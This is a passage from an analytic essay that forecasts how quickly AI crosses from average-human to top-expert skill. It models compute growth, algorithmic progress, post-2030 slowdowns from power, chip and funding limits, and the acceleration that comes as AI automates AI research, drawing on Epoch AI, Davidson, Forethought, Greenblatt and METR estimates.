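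For a width measured on modern transformers, the 0.5 OOMs a year may therefore be too high. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the innovations that help equally at every scale improved efficiency by only a factor of 2.6 over 11 years, or 0.04 OOMs a year. At that rate, the 2-OOM crossing takes 2.9 years, almost as long as with no algorithmic progress. That rate is probably too low, since the reconstruction leaves out better data and post-training. Patel and Han found 0.2 OOMs a year even when runs stayed the same size, and Epoch AI notes that models improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute. But if many of the gains do need larger runs, algorithmic progress will slow whenever compute growth slows.

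### Gains that effective compute misses

Some innovations save no compute but make larger training runs possible, for example by keeping them stable across many thousands of chips. Patel and Han think this was the main contribution of research on model design. The forecast already includes these gains in g, so adding them to a would count them twice.

Post-training is harder to include because developers publish little about how much compute it uses. The 2024 study left it out. Epoch AI cites research by Davidson and others in which individual post-training methods usually improved models as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 30. It also cites an informal estimate from Anthropic of a threefold gain per year, for which Anthropic gave no reasoning.

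These gains can arrive suddenly. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* puts the roughly tenfold compute saving from reasoning models on a par with the transformer's, at least on some benchmarks. If a method worth 1 OOM appears during a crossing, that 1 OOM can be subtracted from the width, like an investment jump. The 2-OOM crossing then takes 0.9 years instead of 1.7, and the 4.2-OOM crossing takes 2.8 instead of 3.7. But if *a* already includes post-training, as Anson Ho's guess of 10 times a year does, subtracting the method would count it twice.

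The reviewer of Davidson's report doubts that an efficiency multiplier can describe such changes at all. The reviewer argues that a model that writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers is doing something different in kind from a model that answers at once. Perhaps no amount of extra training compute would have given the older method the same ability, in which case the gain has no equivalent in OOMs.

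Longer reasoning also takes more computation each time the model runs. If longer reasoning helps average-level and expert-level models equally, AI reaches both levels earlier and T stays the same. The crossing becomes shorter if longer reasoning helps stronger models more, or if developers let models compute for longer as the crossing proceeds. In that case, the first AI to match the best experts may be expensive to run, and most users may have to wait until the price falls.

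## When compute growth slows after 2030

The estimates so far assume that training compute keeps growing 4- to 5-fold a year until AI reaches top-expert level. If AI reaches average human level at a task in the late 2020s, compute growth could slow before AI matches the top experts, because training runs cannot get much longer and developers face limits on power, chips and money. AI would then take longer to reach top-expert level than these estimates suggest.

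### How long a training run can last

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* covers 42 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest of its time. Their training compute grew 4.8 times a year, and their training runs became about 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the compute growth to longer runs, but measured on a logarithmic scale, the share is closer to a fifth. On this trend, frontier runs would last a full year by about March 2029. Epoch AI gives two different 90% intervals for that date, 2026 to 2036 and February 2028 to November 2030.

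Runs much longer than a year make little sense while the technology improves quickly. A developer that starts a run commits itself to the chips and methods it has that day, while one that waits can use better ones. Suppose the chips and algorithms available to a new run improve at an instantaneous rate r. A run of L years that must finish by a given date then delivers effective compute in proportion to:

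L × e^(−rL)

This is largest when L = 1 / r. If algorithms add 0.5 OOMs a year and larger, faster clusters add another 0.5, r is 2.3 and the best run lasts about five months. Epoch AI's most aggressive scenario gives a similar maximum of six months. If combined growth slowed to 0.45 OOMs a year, the best length would rise to almost a year. A slowdown would make longer runs worthwhile, but the extra length would only double a run's compute once.

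Once training runs stop getting longer, Epoch AI's fit implies that training compute will grow by a factor of 3.2 a year, or 0.5 orders of magnitude. At that rate, the two orders of magnitude between average human and top expert would take 4.0 years to cross through compute growth alone, instead of 3.1. Developers could make up the difference only by giving frontier runs an ever larger share of the world's chips.

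### Power, chips and data

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated the largest training run that each of several constraints would allow by 2030.

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030, in FLOP | Supply assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 1 to 5 gigawatts |
| Power across several US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 2 to 45 gigawatts |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents |
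| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens |
| Delays between successive steps of training | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | Current designs of chip clusters |

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would run short first, then chips. Its power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 27 megawatts to train. A run that size would be 5,000 times larger than Llama's. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long, which spreads out the energy use. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24. The run would still need about 200 times as much power as Llama's training did, or about 6 gigawatts.

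The largest known training run as of late 2026 is GPT-6 Astra, at 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 2.3 orders of magnitude below 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. To reach that level by the end of 2030, the record would have to grow by a factor of 3.4 each year. That is slower than the trend since 2020, but much faster than the growth between Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra.

Several of the constraints have also tightened. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) describes a scramble for grid connections, chips and capital. The agency expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last until at least the end of 2027. Its *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) also lists advanced chip packaging, transformers, gas turbines and new transmission lines as constraints. Some American developers are avoiding the wait for a grid connection by burning gas on site, but they have to build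 30 to 70% more generating capacity than they need, and gas turbines are scarce too.

The agency's annual outlook, published in November 2026, emphasises the grid. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports that 93 large AI sites would together need around 50 gigawatts, and concludes that grids are a tighter bottleneck than chips. The Chinese financial site Eastmoney reports in *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026) that planned data centres in some of the main growth markets would need more electricity than today's peak demand, though developers will not build all of them.

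None of this means that compute growth will stop. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports the outlook's projection that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030. This is slightly more than the 950 in the agency's special report. A 6-gigawatt training run would need about an eighth of the power planned for those 93 sites. Grid shortages limit the total supply of computing more than they limit any single run.

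### Money

Spending has not slowed yet. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page shows Anthropic's spending on compute growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion a year. If its spending kept growing at that pace for four more years, Anthropic would spend $10 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of the world's economic output.

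Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, makes the same argument about single training systems. He estimates that OpenAI's 2026 system in Abilene, Texas, costs $22 to $28 billion, and that the cost of such systems grows 2.35 times a year. At that rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he considers borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks nobody will pay unless AI has become far more capable by then. Outside investors have a growing influence on this spending because, according to the IEA, technology companies can no longer fund data centres from their balance sheets alone.

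Large projects also take longer, so investors learn less often whether the last round paid off. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from September 2025, estimates that renting chips takes almost no time, buying them about half a year, and building a data centre one to two years. Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. On the trend at the time, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of computing hardware around 2030, but longer lead times delay this to around 2035. The estimate is rough, and xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, but Epoch AI is confident about the direction of the effect.

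The case for a slowdown before 2030 is weaker. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concludes that compute growth will probably continue until then, and lists investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons it might not.

### Growth after the limits bind

Once spending levels off, training compute can still grow as chips improve and factories expand. The table compares several assumptions about this slower growth. In the rows that depend on cheaper computing, except Nesov's, computing per dollar grows 1.49 times a year, which is the current rate.

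| Basis | Assumption | Growth per year | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov | Spending stops growing, chips keep getting cheaper | 1.4 times | 0.15 |
| A reader's reply to Nesov | Chip production grows 1.3 times, chips improve 1.2 times | 1.56 times | 0.19 |
| IEA electricity projection | AI data centres use three times as much power in 2030 as in 2025 | 1.6 times | 0.20 |
| Epoch AI, median scenario | Spending on the largest run grows 20% a year | 1.8 times | 0.25 |
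| Epoch AI, aggressive scenario | Spending on the largest run grows 30% a year | 1.9 times | 0.29 |
| Epoch AI, longer lead times | OpenAI's hardware reaches $1 trillion in 2035 | 2.3 times | 0.37 |

The two scenarios come from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). In the median scenario, investment in the largest run triples every year until it reaches $200 billion in 2030, after which power and chip supply limit it. The electricity row combines the IEA's projection with Epoch AI's estimate that chips' computing per watt grows 1.28 times a year. The row's growth estimate is probably too low, because the same calculation for 2025, when AI data centres used 50% more electricity, gives growth of 1.9 times, while the world's stock of AI computing power has been growing 3.3 times a year.

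A rate of 0.2 OOMs a year is therefore a reasonable, slightly pessimistic choice for the years after 2030. Forecasters have underestimated compute growth before. Bio Anchors, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra for Open Philanthropy, forecast the arrival of transformative AI by comparing training compute with the computation done by brains. Davidson reads it as implying growth of 0.36 OOMs a year at first and 0.26 later, which means 4 OOMs would take 11 to 15 years. Training compute alone has since grown nearly twice as fast as the higher rate. A slowdown in the 2030s would bring growth back to about the pace Cotra expected.

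### Adding up a changing rate

For a single slowdown, the rule that accumulated growth must equal W gives a simple formula. If growth runs at r₁ for the first t₁ years of the crossing and at r₂ afterwards, and the first phase does not complete the crossing, then:

T = t₁ + (W − r₁t₁) / r₂

This example assumes a width of 3 OOMs, between the reference widths of 2 and 4.2, and a crossing that starts in January 2029. Training compute grows by 0.65 OOMs a year until January 2031 and by 0.2 after that. The table shows how much of the width AI has covered by the end of each year, first from compute alone and then with algorithms adding 0.5 OOMs a year. In the last column, algorithmic progress halves to 0.25 OOMs a year when compute growth slows.

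| End of year | Compute alone | With steady algorithmic progress | With algorithmic progress halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 0.65 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 2030 | 1.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 2031 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 2.75 |
| 2032 | 1.70 | complete | 3.20 |
| **Crossing time** | **10.5 years** | **3.0 years** | **3.6 years** |

Without a slowdown, the crossing would take 4.6 years from compute alone and 2.6 years with algorithmic progress included. The slowdown more than doubles the compute-only figure, because 1.7 of the 3 OOMs remain in 2031 and each takes five years from then on. It adds much less time when algorithms are also improving, because AI covers over three quarters of the width before growth slows.

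The example may overestimate compute growth in 2029 and 2030. If training runs stop getting longer in early 2029, compute grows by only 0.5 OOMs a year in those two years, and the crossing with steady algorithmic progress takes 3.4 years instead of 3.0.

### Whether algorithms slow down too

Researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, which need chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model this with an equation that economists use for the growth of ideas. If A is the efficiency of algorithms and E is the compute spent on experiments, then:

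dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The constant λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate of algorithms, which varies with E^λ / A^β. That rate can only stay constant if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

The rate of algorithmic progress depends on how fast the supply of experiments grows. If the supply stayed fixed, progress would gradually slow toward zero. If experimental and training compute grow together, halving their growth rate also halves the rate of algorithmic progress, so any passage from average human to top expert that begins after the slowdown takes twice as long.

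In the 3-OOM example, compute growth falls from 0.65 to 0.2 OOMs a year, so under this model algorithmic progress falls from 0.5 to 0.15. A crossing that starts in January 2029 then takes 4.0 years, longer than if algorithmic progress had only halved.

The model leaves out researchers, who also produce ideas. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add them, using estimates for OpenAI, where staff numbers have grown by a factor of 1.6 a year. Halving compute growth then slows AI's overall progress by about 45% instead of 50%. For the sharper slowdown in the example, under the same estimates, algorithmic progress falls to 0.29 OOMs a year if hiring continues, and the crossing takes 3.4 years. Hiring might not continue, though, because the same investors pay for both staff and chips.

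Whitfill and colleagues apply their model to the *time horizon*, which the AI evaluation organisation METR defines as the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. At 50% reliability, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while OpenAI's research compute also grew steadily. In OpenAI's own spending projections, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Using those projections, they project that AI will reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if the past trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

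Their evidence for the model is limited. It predicts that, with algorithms fixed, the logarithm of the time horizon rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. They checked this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families and found a good fit over about four orders of magnitude, but they inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and the line seemed to flatten at the top. If the flattening is real, the delays are longer, and a one-week horizon would come seven years late instead of two.

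Others expect a milder effect. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) expects compute limits to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, and developers to partly compensate by investing more in algorithms. Companies have more reason to use their current cluster well when they can't count on a bigger one next year. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) goes further, arguing that AI researchers could speed up algorithmic progress even without more hardware, a possibility that Whitfill and colleagues exclude by assumption.

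Algorithmic progress would also take time to slow. Another reader of Nesov's post guessed, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding compute and staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. With that delay, the 3-OOM crossing from 2029 would take close to 3.0 years instead of 3.6, finishing in January 2032, before algorithmic progress had halved. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the adjustment takes months while compute is growing fast, and somewhat longer in a slowdown.

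### Why the start date matters

In Whitfill and colleagues' forecast, harder milestones are delayed more because AI goes through more years of slow growth before reaching them. The same is true within the human range. The table gives the crossing time for four widths and four start dates, assuming effective compute grows by 1.15 OOMs a year until January 2031 and by 0.45 OOMs a year afterwards.

| Compute width | Starts January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 | January 2031 |
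|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 OOMs | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.8 years | 3.3 years |
| 2 OOMs | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 2.9 years | 4.4 years |
| 3 OOMs | 2.6 years | 3.6 years | 5.1 years | 6.7 years |
| 4.2 OOMs | 3.7 years | 6.2 years | 7.8 years | 9.3 years |

Starting in 2031 instead of 2027 multiplies every crossing time by about 2.6, so a 2-OOM crossing that begins in 2031 takes longer than a 4.2-OOM crossing that begins in 2027. AI would therefore pass quickly from average human to top expert in skills where it is already close to the average human, but could take several times as long in a skill it only begins to acquire in the 2030s, even if the range is no wider.

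A slowdown partway through the crossing also shifts more of the time to the upper part of the range. If the range is 4.2 OOMs wide and the crossing starts in January 2029, AI covers the lower 2.3 OOMs in two years and needs more than four years for the remaining 1.9. It would spend about two thirds of the crossing as a strong performer that the best experts still beat.

The date of the slowdown is at least as uncertain as the start of the crossing, and an error in either has a similar effect. The 3-OOM crossing that starts in January 2029 would take 6.7 years if growth slowed that month instead of in 2031. If growth slowed in 2033, the crossing would take 2.6 years and end before the slowdown.

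## Why a constant rate understates the crossing in AI research skill

An AI that becomes good at AI research helps its developer find better algorithms, those algorithms produce an AI that is even better at research, and the search speeds up again. Algorithmic progress therefore accelerates while AI is still crossing the human range in this skill, so a forecast that assumes a constant rate overestimates how long the crossing takes. Chess has no such feedback, because a program that rises from average play to champion level does nothing to speed up the development of the next chess program.

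To include the feedback, the rate has to depend on how far AI has come. Let x be the number of OOMs of effective compute that AI has covered since the bottom of the range, and let m(x) be the factor by which AI's help multiplies algorithmic progress at that point. Then:

T = ∫₀ᵂ dx / (g + a × m(x))

The factor applies only to algorithms. Training compute depends on chips, power and money, which better AI researchers cannot supply much faster within a few years.

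Take the 4.2-OOM width, from the median to the best member of a profession, with g = 0.65 and a = 0.5. Suppose m rises in a straight line from 1 at the bottom of the range to 5 at the top. Effective compute then grows by 1.15 OOMs a year at the start and 3.15 at the end, and the integral gives:

T = 4.2 / (3.15 − 1.15) × ln(3.15 / 1.15) = 2.1 years

At a constant rate, the crossing takes 3.7 years. The factor at the top is a guess, and the table shows how the result depends on it.

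| Factor at the top of the range | Crossing time | First OOM | Last OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no feedback) | 3.7 years | 0.87 years | 0.87 years |
| 2 | 3.0 years | 0.83 years | 0.63 years |
| 3 | 2.6 years | 0.79 years | 0.49 years |
| 5 | 2.1 years | 0.73 years | 0.34 years |
| 12 | 1.3 years | 0.58 years | 0.17 years |

The first order of magnitude of training compute takes nearly as long as it would at a constant rate, because an AI that is only as good as an average AI researcher adds little to what the developer's staff already do. Most of the time saved comes as the AI nears top-expert level, but a slowdown in compute growth would add time at that stage.

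The crossing time depends on how m grows as well as on the value it reaches. If m grows by the same proportion with each OOM, instead of by the same amount, it stays low for longer and the crossing takes 2.4 years.

AI will also cross the human range faster in skills such as chess or law if it does so while AI researchers are speeding up algorithmic progress, even though those skills don't contribute to the speed-up. In AI research, the acceleration necessarily comes during the crossing, because the AI's growing research skill helps cause it.

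### What the published models predict

The best-known simulation of this feedback, Davidson's, covers his 4-OOM gap between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. In it, crossing the gap takes 12 years if AI doesn't help with research or the wider economy, and 5 years if it does.

The estimate of the speed-up comes from a model that divides research into tasks. If AI takes over a share x of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, and total research output rises by a factor of at least 1 / (1 − x). Output rises further if the AIs also do far more of their own tasks than people did, but the remaining human tasks limit the gain. Under Davidson's assumption about how strongly they limit it, output rises by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − x)³. Automating half of the tasks therefore raises output between 2 and 8 times, and automating three quarters raises it between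 4 and 64 times. The gains get steeper as x rises, which suggests that a straight-line rise sets m too high early in the crossing and too low late in it.

Davidson then ran the simulation with many combinations of inputs, and the median passage took about 3 years. That median reflects a gap smaller than 4 OOMs. If the most demanding AI needs little training compute, the gap below it cannot be large, so excluding impossible combinations lowers the median gap to about 3.3 OOMs and the median time to about 4 years. Davidson also allows that research may be easier to automate than other work, which lowers the median time to about 3 years.

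Davidson's results for research tasks alone are closer to a crossing in AI research skill. The median time to go from 20% to 100% of the tasks in software and hardware research is 4.3 years, and 80% of the runs take between 1.6 and 14.6 years. This takes longer than it does for the whole economy because it can begin earlier, before automation has sped up progress much. Davidson also chose a cautious starting rate for algorithms, a doubling every two and a half years, or 0.12 OOMs a year. The rate used here, 0.5 OOMs a year, is four times as fast.

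In an essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates how fast AI would improve after the crossing. He defines full automation as the point where a company could remove all but a handful of its human researchers and slow its progress by less than 5%. His median guess is that better software would add 6 orders of magnitude of effective compute in the first year after that point, as much as AI gained in about five years at the earlier pace. He imagines 20,000 copies of an AI, each about as good as the tenth-best human research scientist and 50 times as fast, together doing the work of a million such scientists.

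Six OOMs a year from software is 12 times the usual 0.5. If m rose to 12 by the end of the crossing, the 4.2 OOMs would take 1.3 years, as in the last row of the table above. But his figure is an average over a year in which the AIs keep improving, so m could be lower on the day they match the best experts.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* reaches a similar range by simulation. A *software intelligence explosion* is a period in which AI keeps accelerating its own progress through better software, without new chips. The simulation starts with AI that matches top experts in every part of AI research. The paper concludes that progress over the following year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as today's overall pace and might be more than 10 times, but that 30 times would take a major paradigm shift.

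Those multiples refer to progress from compute and software together, which *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates at about 1 OOM a year. With no new chips, all progress has to come from software, so a 3-fold speed-up means 3 OOMs a year from software, or 6 times its usual contribution. A factor of 5 at the top of the range is therefore slightly below the low end of Forethought's forecast and well below Greenblatt's.

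### Diminishing returns to research

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model diminishing returns with nearly the same equation that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker use for a compute slowdown:

dA/dt ∝ A^φ × F^λ

The exponent φ replaces 1 − β, so the faster ideas become harder to find, the smaller φ is. F is the whole research effort, combining people, AIs and experiments, rather than experiments alone.

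Suppose AIs do all the research and chips are not a constraint. Algorithms that are twice as efficient let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so F grows in proportion to A. The proportional growth rate of A then varies with A^(φ + λ − 1). This rate keeps rising if φ + λ is greater than 1 and stops rising otherwise.

Progress accelerates if doubling cumulative research more than doubles the efficiency of algorithms. Davidson's fit to past data gives 1.25 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research, though he calls his estimate of research spending shaky. At that rate, each doubling of efficiency takes 13% less time than the one before, whereas at a rate of 0.8 each would take 19% longer.

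Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also favors acceleration. It estimates that the efficiency of language models has been doubling about every six months, probably faster than the research effort behind it has grown. The six months is a compromise between about eight months for training efficiency and four for the cost of running models, and the second figure includes some savings from cheaper hardware. If efficiency is actually doubling more slowly than every six months, the case for acceleration is weaker.

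Before full automation, this condition matters less, because the factor m can rise during the crossing just from AI taking over a growing share of the research, even if returns diminish quickly. But diminishing returns do mean that multiplying the pace of progress by 5 takes much more than 5 times the research. In the example with a factor of 5, algorithms improve by 2.8 OOMs in 2.1 years. On Davidson's fit, that requires cumulative research to grow about 180-fold, while ordinary progress over the same period requires only 7-fold growth.

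### Whether experiments need too much compute

Davidson set out the most serious objection to these forecasts in his 2025 note for Forethought. Experiments need chips, and a company that suddenly has a million AI researchers still has the same number of chips for them to share.

Economists describe this kind of constraint with a CES production function (the letters stand for "constant elasticity of substitution"):

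Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, K the compute available for research and L the amount of research labour, human and artificial. All three equal 1 today. The constant α sets the relative importance of compute, and Davidson takes it to be 0.5. The parameter ρ describes how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour increases, and Y cannot exceed α^(1/ρ).

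The sceptics' number comes from Epoch AI, which pointed to a study of American manufacturing that implies a ρ of −0.4. The top speed is then 0.5^(−2.5), or about 6 times today's, no matter how many AI researchers a company has or how clever they are. Other economic estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which gives top speeds of 2 to about 100 times today's.

| Research labour, compared with today | Pace at ρ = −0.4 | Pace at ρ = −0.2 | Pace at ρ = 0 |
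|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | Unlimited |

The value of ρ makes little difference while AI adds only 10 times today's labour, as it might early in the crossing, but it becomes decisive near the top. Reaching a factor of 5 takes 25 times today's labour if ρ is 0, about 55 times if it is −0.2 and about 1,700 times if it is −0.4. The factor of 12 in Greenblatt's forecast is impossible if ρ is −0.4.

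Davidson thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0 for AI research. The manufacturing studies cover changes of about a factor of 2 in the ratio of labour to capital, but the argument applies their results to changes of several orders of magnitude. Over longer periods, economists find values closer to 0, perhaps because firms reorganise to use whatever they have most of. The studies also measure only the effect of adding workers, while AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be 6 times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

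He also argues that a top speed below 10 is implausible. Unlimited talent could design better experiments, run them at smaller scale, stop failures early and make every part of the software more efficient. It would help a washing-machine factory far less. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments each year.

A sceptic can answer that small experiments are not enough, because some ideas can only be tested in models close to the size of the largest ones. Better algorithms don't increase the number of those experiments, since developers use the compute they save to train more capable models. Davidson replies that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips for a decade, so the number of such experiments has fallen, yet algorithms have kept improving. This shows that progress can continue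 as these experiments become fewer, but not that AI researchers could speed it up tenfold with so few of them.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily compute and labour replace each other, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared the price of compute with researchers' pay and looked at how each company changed its mix of compute and labour. Compute became far cheaper, and the companies bought so much more of it that labour's share of the research budget fell. If the relevant input is raw compute, this means the two replace each other easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 (a ρ of 0.6).

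If the relevant input is the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, the same data support the opposite conclusion. Each such experiment has become more expensive relative to researchers' pay, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on them, as they would if researchers could not do without them. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

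The data are too thin to choose between the two answers, with only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also lacked figures on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

Davidson tentatively estimates a 10 to 40% chance of gaining at least 5 OOMs of effective compute within a year with no new hardware. A factor of 5 at the top of the human range requires much less than that. Developers will also keep adding chips during the crossing, which raises the limit on effective compute.

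Training time is another obstacle, because a new algorithm cannot improve an AI researcher until the developer has trained a model with it. The last OOM in the example takes four months, and Forethought notes that training each generation can take months. Developers could respond with shorter runs. If algorithms improve five times as fast as now, the rule that the best run lasts 1 / r years shortens it from about five months to less than two. Each run then gets a third of the compute it otherwise would, a loss of about 0.5 OOMs, which takes two months to make up at the faster rate of progress.

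### Tasks done by AI and faster progress overall

The share of research that AI performs is easier to measure than the speed-up, and it has risen quickly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude does. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

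By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated on over 90% of it, but did none of it fully autonomously. Because Claude rated its own role, the rise since February is probably more reliable than the percentages themselves.

Claude leads 26% of the work. If it did that share without human help, research output would be 1.35 to 2.5 times as high under Davidson's task model. People still supervise these tasks, which lowers the figure, while Claude's help with most of the remaining work raises it. When ideas are getting harder to find, progress also rises less than proportionally with output.

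Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by August Claude was writing a large majority of the code Anthropic added to its products and systems, but that the company did not believe AI was doubling the speed of its research. Writing code took only part of researchers' time.

The *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which AI agents and people achieve the same improvement. Agents achieve more on smaller budgets and people achieve more on larger ones, because agents tend to find the easy gains quickly and then stall. The first tests, from July 2026, used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. Human contributors need roughly 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour, to cut the training time by 1%.

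Starting from a record set in March, Claude Opus 4.8 cut training time by 1.5% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cut it by 1%, though the contest's maintainer would have accepted only 50 to 60% of those gains. Their expenditure horizons were about $3,300 and $2,300. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made no real progress. People had put about $250,000 of labour into the contest since 2024. On this evidence, agents working alone added very little to overall progress, though stronger models have appeared since and the test leaves out people who work with AI.

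The horizon is also sensitive to the value of human effort. If a 1% gain cost people $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would fall to $120, and at $10,000 it would rise to $14,400.

The speedrun also bears on the two disputes above. The cost of a 1% gain by human contributors stayed about the same as they halved the training time, so ideas did not become noticeably harder to find over that range. One leading contributor said the bottleneck was ideas, not compute. For the agents, however, experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost in most runs, partly because the set-up encouraged them to do too many experiments.

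The only outside measurement of a whole research programme is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks with access to internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

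The estimate comes mainly from Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index, on which scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

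Anthropic's private estimate was closer to METR's than its public statement suggested. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic estimated a speed-up just below 2 in the private version of its August risk report, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Most of it must therefore have come from algorithms, data and training methods. METR guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the index rises steadily with effective compute, a doubled pace means 2.3 OOMs a year instead of 1.15. Training compute still supplies 0.65, which leaves 1.65 for algorithms, or 3.3 times the usual 0.5. The fifth of the acceleration that METR does not attribute to AI would have raised algorithmic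 progress to about 0.73 without AI's help, so that help multiplies algorithmic progress by about 2.3.

That is a rough value for m at a company whose AI was not yet doing any part of the research fully on its own. If it is right, a factor of 5 at the level of the best experts looks modest. Using the 1.4 figure for all developers, the same calculation gives only 1.6, which makes a factor of 5 look less well supported. Both values are based on tasks with clear answers, which may have sped up more than the rest of research.

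### Correcting observed crossing times

Once AI speeds up research, the time it takes to cross the human range understates the width of that range. Greenblatt corrects for this by multiplying the observed time by the average acceleration during it. In his example, AI goes from the level of a median employee at an AI company to that of its best researchers in one year, while progress runs at 3 times its old pace. The gap therefore equals three years of ordinary progress. If full automation then brings five years of ordinary progress in the next year, AI will move 1.7 such gaps beyond the best researchers. Without the correction, a forecaster would predict five gaps.

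The same error makes estimates of W too low. If an observer saw AI cross the range in 2.1 years and assumed the usual 1.15 OOMs a year, they would infer a width of 2.4 OOMs when the true width was 4.2. If METR's central estimate is right, a crossing at Anthropic that took one year between October 2025 and October 2026 would have taken about two years at the earlier pace.

The estimate of 0.5 OOMs of algorithmic progress a year comes mostly from models released before late 2025, when AI contributed little to research, so multiplying it by the speed-up m(x) is valid. A rate measured in 2026 already includes some of AI's help, and Greenblatt warns that multiplying it by the full speed-up would count that help twice.

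## From one task to a broad range of skills

AI research, like any profession, consists of many tasks, and AI reaches average human level at some of them years before others. AI therefore takes longer to go from average human to top expert across a whole profession than at any one task in it. We measure this time from when AI matches the average human at the first task to when it matches the top experts at the last.

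Suppose every task has the same width, W. Let S be the spread of entry points, meaning the number of OOMs of effective compute between AI entering the human range in the first task and entering it in the last. AI needs S OOMs to enter the last task and another W to cross it, so:

total span = (S + W) / growth rate

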